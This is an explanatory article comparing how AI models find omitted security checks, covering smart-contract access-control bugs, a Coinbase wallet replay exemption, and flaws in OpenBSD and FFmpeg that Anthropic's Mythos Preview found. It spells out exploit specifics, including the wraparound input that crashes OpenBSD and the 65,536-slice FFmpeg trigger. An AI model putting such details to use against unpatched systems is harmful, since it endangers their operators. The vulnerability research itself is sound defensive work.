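| A multiplication whose result can exceed the largest number the program can store | omitted check | at least 7 of 8 |
| A function that any caller can use to take tokens, because it never checks who is calling | omitted check | 1 of 8 |
| A safeguard against replayed requests that exempts a function it should cover | weakened condition | 1 of 26 |

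The function in the middle row is a callback that a trading pool is supposed to call during a token exchange. It should check that the caller's address matches the pool's, but it doesn't, so an attacker can call it directly. Only Claude Opus 4.6 found the missing check. GLM-5's output listed several unrelated problems and included nothing about the caller.

The bottom row comes from Coinbase's digital wallet. A wallet can exist on several blockchains, and the program normally checks that an owner's signed request was meant for the blockchain that receives it. The programmers exempted from this check the function that removes an owner by their position in a list. The lists can differ between blockchains, so a request to remove the second owner on one could remove a different person on another. A reviewer who sees the safeguard and the deliberate exemption has to check whether the exemption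 is safe, and again only Opus 4.6 did.

Missing access control may be easier to find in smart contracts than in web applications because functions reserved for an owner often carry a standard label, such as `onlyOwner`, next to their name. An agent can look for powerful functions that lack the label. The callback and the wallet have no such convention, so a reviewer has to know how the pool or the several blockchains work. Chromium OS reviewers and Li and colleagues' models also did better on faults with a recognizable pattern.

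### A missing bound from 1998

Some omitted checks survive in code that many experts have read. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview, the company's own model, had found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. It has since been repaired.

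The flaw is in the code that tracks which data has arrived. When one computer sends numbered bytes to another, the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges, such as 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender then keeps a list of the holes between them, here just 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD checks that the end of the range is within the data it has recently sent, but never checks the start.

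The missing check looks harmless because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. A reviewer could notice the omission and reasonably decide that it didn't matter.

It matters because of another weakness, which crashes the machine if one acknowledgement removes the only hole in the list and also adds a new hole at the end. The program then tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists. It should be impossible for one acknowledgement to do both, because the start of the range would have to be at or below 11, to remove the old hole, and also above 20, the highest byte already acknowledged, to add a new one.

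OpenBSD compares two positions, *a* and *b*, by subtracting them and testing whether the result is negative:

```c
(int)(a - b) < 0
```

The result has 32 bits, so it wraps around: a difference of 2,147,483,648 (2³¹) becomes −2,147,483,648. Now suppose the attacker sends a start of 2,147,483,659, which is 11 + 2³¹. The program makes two comparisons:

- Start minus 11 is 2,147,483,648, which wraps around to a negative number. The program concludes that the start is below 11.
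- 20 minus the start is −2,147,483,639, which is also negative. The program concludes that the start is above 20.

Both conditions hold, and the machine crashes. A bound on the start would have kept it close to the real data, where the subtraction works. The omitted check is dangerous only in combination with the other causes, which helps explain how it survived for so long. But nobody knows how many people read those lines in 27 years, so the flaw's age doesn't give a detection rate for human reviewers.

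#### The search behind the discovery

Carlini and colleagues gave the model a copy of the program in a closed environment and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run it and test for suspected bugs. Each run focused on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy of the model then assessed whether reported bugs were real and important.

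About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, found this flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Few projects could afford a thousand runs on every proposed change, and no human reviewer gets a comparable number of attempts.

The same researchers report a missing upper bound in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each frame, called slices, with a counter that has no limit. It then stores the numbers in a table whose largest possible value, 65,535, also means "no slice". Ordinary videos have a few slices per frame, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536. The program then treats an empty place as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a change in 2010 made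 it exploitable. Human reviewers had missed it, as had automated tests that feed FFmpeg millions of random files. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a critical flaw, because an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program.

These examples come from a list of successes that Anthropic selected. They show that a 2026 model can find omitted checks that people and automated tests had missed for many years. They don't show how many others the model missed in the same files, so they can't be used to calculate recall.

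Both flaws also make a program crash or misuse its memory. The researchers concentrated on this type partly because it is easy to confirm, since standard software detects the misuse when the model runs its attack. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs found by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. Missing authorization has no equivalent test. When UDisks let an ordinary user overwrite the header of an encrypted disk, the program ran as written, and only someone who knew that the user should have been refused could recognize the fault.
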